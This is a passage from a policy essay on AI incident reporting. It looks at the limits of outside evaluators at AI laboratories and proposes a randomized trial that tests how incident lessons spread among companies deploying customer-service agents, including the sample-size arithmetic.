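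NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who says the assessors have narrow scopes and no access to OpenAI's internal messages. Employees outside an approved list can have substantive discussions with Apollo's team only after the team has involved OpenAI. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The assessors also differ in their independence. Transluce accepts no payment, while Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire.

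Evaluators could still help in two ways. They can look for incidents that a company has not reported, as nuclear inspectors do, which would reveal when the largest developers fail to report. An evaluator that works in several companies can also notice a problem they share. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so these four competitors are willing to give the same outsider access. METR reported that, with any exceptions noted in the text, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. For lessons to move between the companies, their contracts would have to let the evaluator send the others a short private warning, for example to check whether a training penalty is being applied to a model's written reasoning, without naming the company where it found the problem or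 explaining that company's methods.

None of this would reach the retailer, whose refunds an evaluator inside a laboratory never sees.

### A trial

An operator could test the conditions on deployers of one kind of agent. Customer-service agents would suit this test because they are common, most of their mistakes are minor, and auditors can use their logs to count incidents independently. For example, 200 companies could join for a year and let auditors read a sample of their logs.

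1. The operator randomly assigns half the companies to report to their software supplier and half to a neutral body, with the same form and the same legal protection. Within each half, a random 50 get a reply from an analyst and the rest get an automatic receipt.
2. Auditors count incidents in the sampled logs and work out what share each group reported.
3. For each lesson, the operator randomly picks 100 companies to receive it at once, half as a written bulletin and half as a bulletin with a test case. The others get it three months later. Lessons about serious harm go to everyone immediately.
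4. Before the delayed group hears of the lesson, auditors run a hidden version of the test on a copy of every company's agent.
5. After each model upgrade, the operator replays every lesson's test with and without the fix.

The first two steps would separate the effect of a neutral operator from the effect of replies, which no industry has done. Steps 3 and 4 would measure uptake by testing whether the agents still fail, so a company couldn't pass by claiming to have read the bulletin. The last step would measure the rate of decay, which is still missing. It needs more repeated runs than Hassanzadeh Aliabadi could do, since a failure that occurs in one run out of five needs 14 runs to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once.

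If 30 percent of the companies without a lesson failed the hidden test, comparing 100 warned companies with 100 unwarned ones would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate to 14 percent. Detecting a drop to only 25 percent would take about 1,250 results on each side. Twenty lessons would give 2,000 on each side, but results from the same company are not independent, so the estimate would be less precise than one from 2,000 independent results. Comparing the bulletin with the test case would be harder still, because each group would be half the size.

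Companies that agree to open their logs are probably more candid than most, and they may report more because auditors are watching. The trial would also provide little evidence about laboratories that compete to build the strongest models, or about failures too rare to occur in a year. It could still provide negative evidence at low cost. If companies with the test cases fail as often as companies without them, the most promising way to make AI lessons last will have failed under favourable conditions.
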